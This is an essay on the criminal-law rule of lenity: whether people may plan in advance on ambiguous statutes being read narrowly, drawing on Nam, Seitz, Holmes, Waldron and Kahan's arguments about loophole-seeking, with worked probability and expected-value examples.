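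Steve reads the opinion in Joe's case and understands that the law prohibits clearly dangerous driving. He pictures a clear case as driving at 80 or more, so he drives at 70. The new rule covers 70, but its wording has misled Steve just as the old wording misled Joe. If notice was a good reason to acquit Joe, it is also a good reason to acquit Steve. The court then has to read the statute as starting at 80, and the next reader pictures a clear case as 90 and drives at 80.

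The boundary retreats by ten miles per hour each time people learn of the last ruling and make plans based on it. Nam thinks that continuing forever would be absurd, since many dangerous drivers would go free, and that any stopping point would be arbitrary.

If the court excuses Joe, it tells him that driving at 60 is dangerous and that he should not have done it, but it acquits him. The rule still prohibits driving at 60 or above. Steve clearly violated it by driving at 70, so the court convicts him.

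Steve might object that he knew about the excuse and relied on it. Nam replies that excuses are not meant to guide conduct. It would be odd to read the insanity defense as advice to be insane before committing a homicide. Similarly, an offender waiting out a limitation period cannot complain if the legislature extends it. Because an excuse is not a conduct rule, the state does not owe people precise notice of its scope, or a second excuse if they misjudge it. This is close to Dan-Cohen's account of duress, except that nobody has to keep the excuse secret.

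Nam's excuse still leaves a gap because it depends on how clear the statute is, not on what the defendant believed. A driver who has studied Joe's case and deliberately drives at 69 also goes free. In practice, punishment would start at 70 instead of 60. The excuse stops the boundary from moving a second time, but drivers who know about it can still go almost ten miles per hour faster without being punished. Dan-Cohen would call this a conduct side effect.

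### How far would the boundary move?

The regress assumes that readers picture only the clear cases and that courts cannot draw exact lines. The first assumption has some support. Nam takes it from Solan's discussion of research on categories, which people tend to represent by typical members. Holmes made a similar assumption in *McBoyle* when he wrote that the word "vehicle" calls up a picture of something moving on land.

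But most people never read the statute. *The Fair Notice Fiction* (2024) argues that notice to the public through statutory text has always been a fiction, because only legal elites know how to read such texts. Nam accepts that many defendants have not read the law, and says that the test is how an ordinary reader would understand the text. This test works for Joe, but less well for Steve, who reads court opinions and knows about lenity. To be misled, Steve would have to realise that the statute now covers only clearly dangerous driving, but not notice that "clearly dangerous" has borderline cases too. Somebody who has just read Joe's case is unlikely to miss that, and if Steve does notice, the law has not misled him. If the court instead considers only ordinary readers, it is considering people who mostly have not heard of Joe. As an argument about notice, the regress therefore probably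 stops after a step or two.

It is more convincing as a description of what happens when people plan. Suppose Steve knows that courts acquit in borderline cases, works out where the new borderline is, and drives at that speed. A court that gives defendants the benefit of every doubt has to acquit him too, and the next driver starts from his speed. The borderline keeps moving as long as drivers go up to it and courts treat cases there as doubtful, even if nobody is mistaken about anything.

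The boundary might not move far. The ten-mile-per-hour steps are an assumption, and Nam concedes in a footnote that they could shrink. If each step were half the size of the one before, the boundary would go from 60 to 70, 75 and 77.5, and would never reach 80, even after an endless series of acquittals. Nam suspects that most people would still find this absurd, but it is much less alarming than a limit that rises forever.

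Nam reports that many readers have suggested that the court draw an exact line by announcing that 70 is dangerous. Nam answers that this would settle the matter only for Birch Avenue on a Wednesday morning. Under the statute, courts must consider the road and the traffic, so they would need another number for Grove Street on a Saturday evening, and they cannot produce one for every street and hour. Some words, such as "vehicle", cannot be turned into numbers at all.

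That seems right about speed, but a court can draw a line without a number. In *McBoyle* the Court chose between vehicles that run on land and self-propelled vehicles in general, and in *Santos* between profits and receipts. Each ruling left people who planned around it with less uncertainty than before, though perhaps still some. *Van Buren*, for example, left open whether a written policy alone, without a password or other technical barrier, can put a file off limits. The regress is a serious problem mainly for words of degree, such as "dangerous" or "unreasonable".

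### Is there anything to excuse?

Nam's excuse applies only if Joe did something the law forbids. In the driving example he did, because the example stipulates that dangerous driving starts at 60, whether or not anyone can tell. Real statutes may not contain hidden answers like that. If Congress's words leave open whether an aeroplane is a vehicle, a court that says "you broke the law, but we will not punish you" has itself extended the law to aeroplanes. People who base lenity on legislative supremacy will say that judges must not do this. In *Wiltberger*, Marshall held that Congress had not applied the manslaughter statute to rivers, rather than excusing the defendant for violating it.

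Nam replies that the excuse would have nearly all the same effects. No one would go to prison under an unclear statute, and Congress would still be under pressure to write clearer ones. Courts could often avoid deciding what the statute means, since the excuse would settle the case. But this last point is hard to reconcile with the solution to the regress, which needs the court to affirm that driving at 60 is still dangerous. If the court says nothing about Joe's driving at 60, the rule stays as unclear as it was, and if the court condemns it, the court is deciding what the crime covers, even if nobody is punished.

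The argument from legislative supremacy shows only that one statute did not forbid the act. A killing on the Tigris was still wrong, and may well have been a crime under Chinese law.

In *Two Rules of Legality in Criminal Law*, Westen (2007) agrees that lack of notice works as an excuse, since a person who could not have known about a rule did not show disrespect for the community by breaking it. But he thinks lenity rests on a different principle, that a court should not punish people in a community's name unless it can confidently say that the community regards their conduct as deserving that punishment. He compares lenity to the presumption of innocence because both favour acquittal in cases of doubt, though lenity concerns doubt about the scope of the offence rather than the facts.

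The comparison with the presumption of innocence helps the employee less than it seems to. The presumption is plainly a decision rule. A thief acquitted for lack of evidence has still stolen, and the presumption does not permit theft when there are no witnesses. If lenity is the same sort of rule, it does not permit anything either.

Doubt about the facts does differ from doubt about what a statute means, though. A defendant either took the money or didn't, whatever the prosecutor can prove, but there may be no fact about whether Congress prohibited something it never considered. If a doubtful statute has a right answer that is hard to find, someone who acts on the wrong reading has broken the law, even if a court later acquits them out of caution. But if the statute doesn't settle whether the act is prohibited, they haven't broken the law.

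### A home made of boxes

Seitz asks how lenity applies to defences and reaches a very different conclusion from Nam. His main example is Joseph Matos, who slept in a shelter of cardboard boxes under the awning of a New York shop. One night two drunk students kicked the boxes, and Matos came out with a knife, stabbed one student and slashed the other. Prosecutors charged him with assault, and he faced twenty-two years in prison. Matos argued that he was defending his home. New York law allows people to stop an intruder from entering their dwelling and committing a crime there, but it does not make clear whether a pile of boxes is a dwelling. The definition includes structures people use for overnight lodging, but courts have held that a hallway between two apartments is not a dwelling.

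Seitz argues that the judge should resolve this doubt in Matos's favour. Defence of the home is a justification, so it makes the act permissible. A broader justification narrows the crime, so a duty to read crimes narrowly is also a duty to read justifications broadly. Insanity, by contrast, is an excuse. If Matos had been insane, the stabbing would still have been a crime, and a broader definition of insanity would not narrow the law of assault. So lenity applies to ambiguous justifications but not to ambiguous excuses. Robinson makes the same distinction when he puts justifications among the rules for the public.

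Nam asks what lenity is, while Seitz asks what it applies to. But Seitz's argument works only if lenity helps define what people may do. A rule that merely spared defendants from unfair punishment would have less reason to stop at justifications. Seitz bases lenity on fair notice as well as the separation of powers, so a concern for notice need not lead to Nam's view that lenity is an excuse. One can believe both that people need to know what the law condemns and that they may do anything it has not clearly condemned.

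How lenity is classified also affects what other people may do. Nam quotes the legal scholar Leo Katz, who writes that everyone may help a person whose act is justified and no one may hinder them, but that if the act is only excused, no one may help and everyone may hinder. If lenity settles what the computer statute means, that statute allows a colleague to help the employee with the search. If lenity is an excuse, the colleague would be helping with something wrong.

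Seitz is comfortable with people relying on the rule when they plan ahead. He expects environmental and animal activists to use ambiguous justifications to advance their causes, and he considers this one of the benefits of his view.

Current law is closer to Seitz than to Nam. The instruction to read doubtful statutes narrowly is addressed to judges, but it produces a narrower statute that everyone can follow. Dan-Cohen himself accepts that people often use conduct rules to predict what courts will do, and that the resulting expectations usually give judges a good enough reason to decide accordingly.

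It matters to someone planning ahead whether a court will narrow the statute or find that it was always narrow. Nam treats this as only a question of timing, because the regress arises either way, but it matters more to the employee in 2019. If lenity changes the statute when a court applies it, the employee is acting on a prediction of what the court will do. If the statute was always narrow, the search was lawful from the start. The second view fits better with the courts' practice of applying their interpretations to past acts. Even then, the search is lawful because of what the statute means, not because the employee doubted its meaning.

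## The argument that people may rely on lenity in advance

The employee at the database expects a court to choose the narrow reading and infers that the search is lawful. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. What the law does not clearly forbid, it permits.
2. Courts will treat an ambiguous prohibition as not covering the act.
3. People may plan on the law as courts will apply it.
4. So they may plan on lenity.

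Each of the three premises goes a little further than a principle that judges have endorsed. The argument is tempting because the premises resemble those principles.

### Unpunished and permitted

The opening premise rests on a principle that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004), in *Torture and Positive Law*, states as "everything which is not expressly forbidden is permitted". He thinks it fits individuals but doubts that it fits governments. People set up a state to protect their own liberty, not to give the state liberty too, and the US federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it. So a private employee can point out that no law forbids an act, but an official acting in the government's name needs some authority for it.

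Fair notice is the best support for adding the word "clearly" to the premise. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), a case about a lobbying statute, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that nobody should be criminally responsible for conduct "which he could not reasonably understand to be proscribed". This principle limits when the state may punish someone, but it doesn't show that the law permitted the act, because people sometimes escape punishment for things the law did not permit.

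English law provides a harsh example. In 1967, Parliament decided that two men over 21 who had sex in private would no longer commit a crime. The defendants in *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd* published a magazine with advertisements through which gay men could meet. In 1972, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld their convictions for conspiring to corrupt public morals, even though men who met this way might do nothing criminal. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament had exempted the men from punishment without making their conduct lawful in the full sense, so other people were not free to encourage it. Few people would defend that outcome today, but there is a real distinction between exempting conduct from punishment and making it fully lawful.

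The Supreme Court held that Van Buren had not committed the federal computer crime, but his department's policy still forbade the search. The hypothetical employee who searched the database could likewise win in criminal court and still be fired, and the person whose records the employee read might sue for invasion of privacy.

A defender of the argument can reply that employers' rules and civil claims are irrelevant because the premise concerns only criminal law. If Congress has not made the search a crime, it would be odd to say that the criminal law disapproves of it. This is right if the statute doesn't cover the search, but in 2019 the employee could not tell whether it did. The premise is defensible without the word "clearly", but then the employee can rely only on the statute's correct meaning, which is in doubt.

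The premise also assumes that only a statute can make an act criminal. For centuries English and American judges could punish people without one. In *Second Thoughts about First Principles* (2026), Hasnas discusses *Commonwealth v. Mochan* (1955), in which a Pennsylvania court upheld a man's conviction for making obscene telephone calls although he had violated no criminal statute. Hasnas argues that people had better notice under the old system than they have now, because courts could punish only moral wrongdoing and people know their own society's morality without reading the law. If so, a planner who knows an act is wrong would have little reason to complain about unclear wording. Hasnas nevertheless calls narrow readings essential wherever politicians define the crimes.

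The Lords took a similar step in *Knuller* when they declared that only Parliament could create new offences. They still kept the offence of conspiring to corrupt public morals, which they had recognised in 1961 in the case of a man who published a directory of prostitutes.

### The court may see no ambiguity

Whether the premise about what courts will do is true depends on what "ambiguous" means. If it covers any prohibition that one can reasonably read either way, the premise is false. In *Thonesavanh*, for example, the man who locked himself in a car did not get the benefit of lenity. In the judges' narrower sense, the premise is true almost by definition, but the planner can't check beforehand whether the statute is ambiguous in that sense.

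A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much lenity might be worth. Suppose that, if the case reaches a court, there is a 30 per cent chance that ordinary interpretation leads the judge to the narrow reading, a 40 per cent chance that it leads to the broad one, and a 30 per cent chance that it leaves the judge in doubt. A judge in doubt has an even chance of thinking the doubt serious enough for lenity. Otherwise the judge picks whichever reading seems slightly better, with an equal chance of either.

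The planner then wins 15 per cent of the time through lenity (half of 30), 30 per cent through ordinary interpretation, and 7.5 per cent through the judge's slight preference. The total is 52.5 per cent, so a planner who felt sure of winning is only slightly more likely to win than to lose.

Without a rule of lenity, and with everything else the same, the planner would win 45 per cent of the time. Lenity adds only 7.5 percentage points, because the planner would have won some of the cases where it applies anyway. Most of the planner's chance of winning comes from the possibility that the judge will think the narrow reading is better.

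The result also depends on how much doubt a court requires, which the justices dispute. In this table only that assumption changes:

| Chance that a judge in doubt applies lenity | Planner wins through lenity | Planner wins in other ways | Planner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 31.5% | 41.5% |

Even if judges in doubt nearly always apply lenity, the planner loses about two times in five. In the table, a win on appeal also counts as a win, however much the planner has gone through by then.

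A good lawyer might do better by relying only on statutes that almost any judge would find hopelessly unclear. But such statutes are hard to find because courts tend to resolve obvious ambiguities early. The remaining ambiguities are more likely to divide judges, who may disagree even about whether the text is ambiguous. It is no easier to predict how courts will apply the related doctrine that lets them strike down vague statutes. *Vagueness as Impossibility* doubts that lower courts and litigants can tell which statutes the Supreme Court would find definite enough, and describes the Court's standard as, at best, "I know it when I see it".

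The planner might also say, fairly, that nobody needs certainty to act, since companies sign contracts and doctors choose treatments without it. But the argument's premise was about what courts will do. If the planner knows only what courts might do, the argument needs another reason why a decent chance of acquittal makes it acceptable to act.

### The bad man's forecast

Justice Holmes may have supplied an argument for relying on lenity in advance. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he described the study of law as preparation for appearing before judges or for helping to "advise people in such a way as to keep them out of court". He suggested that anyone who wants to understand the law and nothing else should look at it as the bad man does, asking only what the courts are likely to do to him.

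Holmes went on to say that by "the law" he meant only prophecies of what courts will do. Lawyers call this the prediction theory. If it is correct, the employee's question is the only legal question, and lenity is part of the answer because judges sometimes apply it.

This helps the employee less than it seems to. If the law is nothing more than forecasts, it contains no permission to rely on, even when the forecast is a 52.5 per cent chance of acquittal. The theory also proves too much, because the bad man also cares whether the police will notice, whether prosecutors will bother and whether the jury will like him. If a city's prosecutors never charge anyone over small thefts, he can plan on that as confidently as on lenity, but nobody would call those thefts lawful.

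A defender of the argument should therefore say that people may plan on how courts will interpret the law, but not on officials' failure to enforce it. This limit is sensible, but Holmes's bad man has no reason to accept it. Only someone like Hart's puzzled man, who wants to obey the law, does. Holmes used the bad man to separate legal questions from moral ones and did not recommend living like him.

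### Close to the line

Holmes's opinions as a judge are more useful to planners. In *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), a U.S. Supreme Court case, he considered the estate of George Bullen, who had moved from Chicago to Wisconsin in 1892 but kept bonds, stocks and notes worth nearly a million dollars in Chicago. Bullen transferred them to a trust company there for his family's benefit but reserved the right to take everything back. He did so once, then set up the trust again, and he received all the income until he died. His heirs argued that Wisconsin could not charge inheritance tax on the fund.

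Holmes declined to call this evasion. When the law draws a line, he wrote, "a case is on one side of it or the other", and someone on the safe side is none the worse for having used everything the law permits. In *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (1930), an oil company had arranged its gasoline sales to avoid a state tax. Holmes wrote that the company's wish to avoid the tax did not matter, because a legal line by its nature leaves people free to deliberately go as near to it as they can without crossing it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1934 that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible and have no patriotic duty to pay more. His case concerned Evelyn Gregory, who had created a company and dissolved it within days to receive some shares at a lower rate of tax.

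Tax planners like to quote these opinions, although the taxpayer lost in all three cases. The judges accepted that people may go up to the line, but held that these taxpayers had crossed it. Bullen's heirs had to pay because he had kept so much control of the fund that Wisconsin could treat it as his until he died. The oil company's sales were taxable despite the paperwork. Hand decided that setting up Gregory's short-lived company was not the kind of business reorganisation Congress had in mind.

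Holmes also used a tax law's purpose to help decide where the line is. In *Bullen* he explained that calling an act an evasion means it is "on the wrong side of the line indicated by the policy", even if the law's wording does not cover it. Fifteen years later, in *McBoyle*, he refused to extend the vehicle-theft statute to aeroplanes merely because a similar policy seemed to apply. A planner can therefore expect a court to stay closer to the words in a criminal case than in a tax case. But misjudging a criminal statute may lead to prison, whereas Bullen's heirs only had to pay the tax.

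### Who bears the risk of a mistake

On 13 May 1949, a drum of carbon disulfide fell off a truck in the Holland Tunnel, which connects New York with New Jersey, and started a fire. According to DeFeis (2015), writing for the Port Authority, which runs the tunnel, the truck did not display the decals required for dangerous cargo. This fire appears to have led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952). According to the student brief *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States*, prosecutors had charged a trucking company over three trips with the chemical, and on the third the load exploded and injured about sixty people.

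A federal regulation told drivers carrying flammable or explosive goods to avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable". The trial court found this too vague and dismissed the charges, but the Supreme Court let the prosecution go ahead. The Court said it was not unfair to make someone who "deliberately goes perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" take the risk of crossing the line.

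The Court limited that risk. To get a conviction, the government had to prove that the company could have used another route that was both commercially practicable and appreciably safer. It also had to prove that the company knew of such a route and deliberately chose the tunnel, or wilfully failed to find out whether there was one. A company that looked honestly for a safer route and found none faced little risk of conviction. Justice Robert Jackson and two colleagues still dissented. Jackson thought that an agency with the power to define crimes should have to write more precisely.

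English judges have been less generous. In *Knuller*, Lord Morris remarked, "Those who skate on thin ice can hardly expect to find a sign" to mark the exact spot where they may fall in. The magazine's publishers had nothing like a list of routes to check. Their guilt depended on whether a jury thought the advertisements corrupted public morals, and even the judges disagreed about the law. In June 1972, William Wells, a member of Parliament, asked the government to consider clarifying the law because of this "conflict of judicial opinion" (Hansard, 1972). A minister replied that any legislation would have to wait for a report from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law.

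Lord Morris's comparison is also a little unfair to the skater. Nobody chooses where the ice on a pond is thin, but people write the criminal law and can make it clearer. If they leave it vague, they bear some responsibility when others misjudge what it prohibits. This is one of the better reasons for having the rule of lenity.

Holmes and *Boyce* can be reconciled. Holmes lets people go up to the line on purpose, and under *Boyce* they are responsible if they misjudge where it is. Under either view, wanting to go close is not a crime, but careful planning does not guarantee safety. Together they support a weaker conclusion than the employee wants. The employee may act on a careful judgment that the statute does not cover the search, but takes the risk that a court will disagree. Lenity somewhat reduces that risk, but does not permit a search that the statute prohibits.

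Even this weaker conclusion mainly helps people with lawyers, because, as *The Fair Notice Fiction* argues, few others know how to read statutes. The conclusion also applies equally to a trucking company that runs into a doubtful rule while making deliveries and to one that searches the regulations for gaps. The legal scholar Dan Kahan worries about this kind of loophole-seeking.

### Wrongs nobody should be measuring

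Anyone who wants to go right up to a line needs to know exactly where it is, but Waldron thinks only some people have a legitimate interest in knowing. He thinks a taxpayer does, and so does a driver who wants to know the speed limit. But he writes that "there are some scales one really shouldn't be on", and his examples are a husband who wants to know how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence, and a professor who wants to know how much he can flirt with students before it counts as harassment.

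Waldron was writing about torture. In 2002 the US Justice Department had sent the White House a memorandum, signed by Jay Bybee, that limited "torture" to the most extreme infliction of pain. Waldron thought the demand for an exact definition came from people who wanted "something to work around, something to game". An interrogator who sets dogs on prisoners already knows that he is doing something very dangerous, legally and morally, so a charge of torture can hardly surprise him.

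The obvious objection is that questioning prisoners is lawful and always involves some pressure, so interrogators need to know how much they may use. Waldron answers with the example of a witness under court order to testify, who faces hard questions and penalties for refusing to answer. He denies that this is a mild form of what torturers do. The law professor Alan Dershowitz argues that prison can hurt a silent witness more than some kinds of torture would. Waldron replies that prison works because people don't want to go there, not because it causes literal pain.

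This part of the argument is less secure than the examples of the husband and the professor because it depends heavily on how one describes the scale. An interrogator will call it a scale of pressure, while Waldron calls it one of brutality. The employee might likewise say that the question is how much personal use of a work computer the law allows, whereas the person whose records the employee viewed would call it prying.

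Pomona College's *Waldron on torture*, a set of notes from a philosophy class, records another doubt. One student pointed out that some of these cases will end up in court, where someone needs a definition to decide whom to convict. That is true, and it is a reason to give judges a definition, but Waldron objects to interrogators who want one so that they can go as far as possible. He even notes in a footnote to his draft that lenity would resolve an ambiguity in the federal torture statute in the defendant's favour. A judge may therefore have to apply lenity to a defendant who should not have planned on it.

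The strongest reason not to extend Waldron's argument to every ambiguous prohibition is that it would burden people like the jogger who stays out of the park. On the broad reading of the computer statute, the same words covered an employee who pried into someone's records and a colleague who read personal email at work. If everyone avoids conduct that might be prohibited, the prying stops, but so does much conduct that is harmless or useful.

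It therefore makes more sense to apply Waldron's test to particular acts than to whole statutes. *Textualism as Fair Notice?* supports this by arguing that notice matters less where the community regards the conduct as wrong and the punishment as fitting, and more where the conduct is innocuous or the punishment is out of proportion. It also reports a survey of American adults in which the severity of the legal consequences influenced whether people thought notice had been fair.

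An imprecise rule doesn't have to deter people from acting. Waldron (2011), in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action*, discusses an Ohio statute that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed. He argues that such a standard guides drivers by making them work out what suits the circumstances. Drivers who ask how fast they can safely go on this road today have less need for an exact number than drivers who ask how fast they can go without being convicted.

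This works for words like "reasonable", but it helps less with a statute about exceeding authorised access. In 2016 several researchers sued the US government because they feared prosecution under the computer statute. Some wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which the sites' terms of service forbade. They could not work out whether this was a federal crime by asking whether their research was reasonable. In 2020 a federal court ruled that breaking a website's terms was not a crime under the statute.

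## How reliance on lenity would reward loophole-seeking

The researchers who sued in 2016 wanted to know what the law prohibited because they were afraid of breaking it. Other people study a criminal statute because they want to do something harmful and hope the legislature forgot to prohibit it. If everyone may rely on lenity in advance, these people have more reason to look for doubtful readings because acting on one is less risky.

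Kahan (1997), in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse*, argues that legislators and judges leave the limits of the criminal law uncertain to discourage people from searching for loopholes. No legislature can list every way of hurting somebody, so some immoral acts will always be legal, and people can find those acts more easily if they can learn exactly what the law prohibits. Kahan calls the strategy "prudent obfuscation". He had already discussed vagueness as a deterrent to loophole-seeking in a 1994 article, *Lenity and Federal Common Law Crimes*, which also criticised lenity. According to Solan, Kahan objected that lenity in practice serves neither fair notice nor the supremacy of the legislature.

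The 1997 essay is about a related rule, that a mistake about the criminal law is no excuse. Holmes had defended that rule by arguing that an excuse would encourage people to stay ignorant of the law. Kahan thinks the best reason for the rule is nearly the opposite, that it discourages people from studying the law and then trusting their own conclusions.

### A prison guard reads the gun law

Julio Marrero was a guard at a federal prison in Danbury, Connecticut. In 1977 police arrested him in a Manhattan club with a loaded pistol and no New York licence. New York's gun law exempted "peace officers", which another statute defined to include correction officers of "any state correctional facility" or of "any penal correctional institution". Marrero took the second phrase to include federal prisons. Kahan reports that a criminal justice instructor had told Marrero the same, and that local dealers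 routinely sold guns to federal guards without asking for a licence.

The trial court agreed with Marrero and dismissed the charge. An appeals court reinstated it by three votes to two. By then, three of the six judges who had considered the exemption had agreed with him. He let his next appeal lapse, so the state's highest court never ruled on what the exemption meant. At trial, the judge did not let the jury consider whether Marrero had made a reasonable mistake, and the jury convicted him.

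In *People v. Marrero* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the conviction by four votes to three. New York excused mistakes of law "founded upon an official statement of the law", including a statement in a statute, and Marrero pointed out that he had relied on a statute. The majority answered that the excuse is for people whom the government has misled, either because a statute permitted the act and a court later struck it down, or because the agency in charge of a law misinterpreted it. The peace-officer statute had never permitted Marrero's gun, so the error was his own, and his instructor and fellow guards had no official power to interpret the statute. The dissenters replied that this reading of the excuse makes no sense, because a person who correctly reads a statute that later turns out to be invalid has not made a mistake about the law.

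The majority worried that excusing such mistakes would lead defendants to come up with "an infinite number" of them and would encourage "game playing and evasion". It also said that its rule encourages people to learn the law. Kahan finds this absurd, since Marrero had gone to some trouble to learn it. A court that wanted people to study the law would excuse reasonable mistakes, because that would protect only those who had studied carefully. In Kahan's view, the court was really worried about people who are "impudently inquisitive".

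Kahan nevertheless defends the result. He thinks Marrero knew how strongly New Yorkers disliked handguns and took advantage of what even Marrero must have seen as an accidental gap. He also points to facts the court did not mention: the prison forbade its guards to carry guns on or off duty, Marrero had given guns to his girlfriend and another companion, and he reached for his own when the police approached. In *Is Ignorance of Fact an Excuse Only for the Virtuous?* (1998), his reply to a critic, Kahan even suggests that trying to exploit a loophole could make Marrero's offence morally worse.

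These facts make Marrero look reckless, but they are weak evidence that he was looking for a loophole. A guard who honestly wanted to know whether he could carry a gun would have read the same statutes and asked the same people.

### Phentermine and designer drugs

Kahan also discusses *State v. King*, in which the prohibition was hard to find. In April 1976, Minnesota prosecutors charged Cleora Olive King with possessing phentermine, a crime that carried up to three years in prison. The statute's own list of controlled substances did not include the stimulant. The day before, the legislature had voted to add it to the list in three months' time, unaware that it had already been controlled for over a year under a regulation the State Board of Pharmacy filed in November 1974. Justice Otis, dissenting, called this "no notice at all in practical effect".

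In *State v. King* (1977), a majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court held that ignorance of the law was no excuse. The state had appealed after the trial court dismissed the complaint, though Kahan mistakenly describes King as appealing a conviction.

Such a system makes little sense as a way to inform the public. Kahan thinks it exists because of designer drugs. The law identifies controlled substances by their chemical composition, so a chemist can alter a banned molecule slightly, keep its effect and sell something that is not on the list. By the time the legislature bans it, the chemist can have another drug ready. Legislators therefore let agencies add substances, which is much faster but makes the list harder to follow. King was not a chemist, and Kahan doubts that she ever looked at the list. He infers from the foil packet hidden in her underwear that she assumed the drug was illegal.

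If a statute bans shotguns with barrels shorter than 17.5 inches, Kahan writes, offenders will cut theirs down to 18. Legislators can instead use broad words, such as "fraud", that courts can apply to schemes nobody foresaw. Kahan's *Some Realism About Retroactive Criminal Lawmaking* (1997) gives a more serious example of loophole-seeking. An employer tells a single mother on probation that unless she has sex with him, he will fire her and falsely accuse her of theft. Suppose he has read the statutes and concluded that this is neither rape, because he threatens no violence, nor extortion, because he demands no money. But extortion statutes typically cover threats made to get a "thing of value", and some courts have held that this includes sex. Kahan asks whether people like the employer should be able to "bank on the persistence of such gaps", and there seems to be little reason to let them.

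The employer cannot be sure what "thing of value" means in the extortion statute, but a list of chemicals is exact, so a chemist whose drug is not on any list has found a real gap. Refusing to excuse mistakes does not stop the chemist from using that gap, because the chemist has made no mistake.

A planner can list the possible readings of an ambiguous prohibition and estimate the odds of each, which is harder to do with a word like "fraud" that courts keep adapting to new schemes. *Vagueness as Impossibility* distinguishes vague statutes, which have no settled meaning, from ambiguous ones, which have a limited number of possible meanings, often two. Marrero's exemption was ambiguous in this sense, more likely through careless drafting than by design.

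### What one search is worth

In a footnote, Kahan uses invented numbers to show that loophole-seeking is worthwhile if courts excuse reasonable mistakes, but not otherwise. Somebody would gain 40 from an act that she believes is illegal, with an expected penalty of 100. She won't do it, because 40 − 100 = −60. At a cost of 5, she can search for a similar act that the law seems not to cover. The search has a 50 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds, she will be 80 per cent sure that the new act is legal.

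If courts excuse reasonable mistakes, she can act on what she finds without risk. The search is then worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15. If they don't, she has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and facing the penalty. Kahan subtracts 0.2 × 100 = 20 from 15, gets −5, and concludes that she will not search.

The −5 is a mistake. She risks the penalty only if she finds something, since otherwise she does nothing, so Kahan should have halved the expected penalty just as he halved the benefit:

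−5 + 0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 100) = +5

Suppose a hundred people search for a loophole, at a total cost of 500. Fifty find nothing and don't act. The other fifty act and gain 2,000 between them, but ten of them turn out to be wrong, at a total expected cost of 1,000 in penalties. After search costs, the group is 500 ahead, or 5 per person. Kahan's calculation applies the penalty to twenty people, a fifth of everyone who searched, when it should apply it to ten, a fifth of those who acted.

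With Kahan's own numbers, then, the search pays even if courts refuse the excuse. To deter it, the expected penalty must exceed 150.

| Expected penalty | Value of the search if courts excuse reasonable mistakes | Value if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +15 | +5 |
| 150 | +15 | 0 |
| 200 | +15 | −5 |

An expected penalty already accounts for the chance of escaping punishment, so if the police catch only half of the people who guess wrong, the punishment for each person caught must exceed 300.

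Part of the argument still holds after the correction. At a penalty of 100, excusing reasonable mistakes triples the return on the search, from 5 to 15. It also raises the most she would pay for the search from 10 to 20. But refusing the excuse stops only searches that cost between 10 and 20, because she would make cheaper ones either way.

On the corrected calculation, Kahan also has a better argument for uncertainty than for harsh penalties. If courts refuse to excuse reasonable mistakes and the penalty stays at 100, searching for a loophole is worthwhile only if she can be more than 70 per cent sure of what she finds. Vague wording could easily keep her below that. Excusing reasonable mistakes would undo this effect, because she would then need only a reasonable belief, however likely it was to be wrong.

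### From mistakes of law to lenity

Lenity raises the return on a search in much the same way, by making it less likely that a court will punish someone who acted on a doubtful reading. Suppose she can find only readings that would have a 65 per cent chance of prevailing without lenity. The search is worth −2.5, so she doesn't search. If lenity adds 7.5 percentage points, as it did in the earlier example of a judge in doubt, the search is worth +1.25. If she could count on lenity whenever her reading was reasonable, the search would be worth the full 15.

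A stronger rule of lenity rewards loophole-seeking more, so Gorsuch's version would reward it much more than Kavanaugh's. The planner in the earlier example had a 52.5 per cent chance of winning. At those odds, acting would not be worthwhile even on a reading that took no effort to find, because an expected penalty of 47.5 outweighs a gain of 40.

A mistake of law excuses a defendant because of what he or she believed, while lenity depends on the statute and protects even a defendant who never read it. McBoyle would have won even if he had never heard of the vehicle-theft act, or had been certain that it covered aeroplanes. If the appeal court had applied lenity to the peace-officer exemption, Marrero and any other federal guard in his position would have gone free without having to prove that they had read anything. But New York had already told its judges not to construe penal statutes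 strictly.

This makes lenity fairer than an excuse that helps only people who study statutes, but also easier to exploit. Legislators can try to limit an excuse to honest people. New Jersey's, as the dissent in *Marrero* notes, covers defendants who use every available means to find out what the law is and conclude in good faith, as a law-abiding and prudent person would, that their act is not a crime. A court applying lenity doesn't ask why the defendant read the statute, so it can't deny lenity to someone who was looking for a loophole. And since lenity settles what the statute means, as Nam points out, one defendant's victory lets everyone else use the same loophole until the legislature closes it.

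### Honest people and prosecutors

An obvious objection to Kahan is that uncertainty also burdens people who mean no harm. His own numbers illustrate this, since an earlier footnote uses the same figures, with the same slip, for a person doing ordinary legal research before deciding whether to act. The result is the same for her as for the loophole-seeker, so anything that makes research less worthwhile for the loophole-seeker also makes it less worthwhile for her.

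Kahan replies that most people can obey the criminal law without reading it. They know that they must not kill, steal or assault anyone, and they assume, usually correctly, that the law forbids much the same things. Uncertainty about exactly where fraud begins does them little harm because they don't want to be anywhere near it. If that uncertainty also keeps someone like Holmes's bad man, who does want to get close, further away, Kahan considers that a benefit. He cites *Boyce Motor Lines* in support.

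In the 1998 reply, Kahan admits that such caution is sometimes a loss. He thinks this depends on whether the doubt concerns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Everyone is better off if a mugger spares a private citizen for fear that the victim is a federal officer. But when a salvager leaves abandoned junk on the ground because it might still belong to someone, a useful thing goes to waste.

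He also claims that loophole-seekers always know they are doing wrong, because otherwise they would never think to look for a way to avoid punishment. This is not convincing, because people look up the law out of fear of prosecution as well as a bad conscience. The researchers who wanted to create fake accounts thought their work was valuable, but they still had good reason to find out whether they could go to prison for it.

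Another objection is that if a statute can mean many things, prosecutors largely decide what it means in practice. *Vagueness Avoidance*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, warns of the "enormous enforcement discretion" that some penal statutes give to prosecutors and police. The Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, notes in *Overcriminalization and the rule of lenity* that the Supreme Court has read federal crimes narrowly partly to avoid this.

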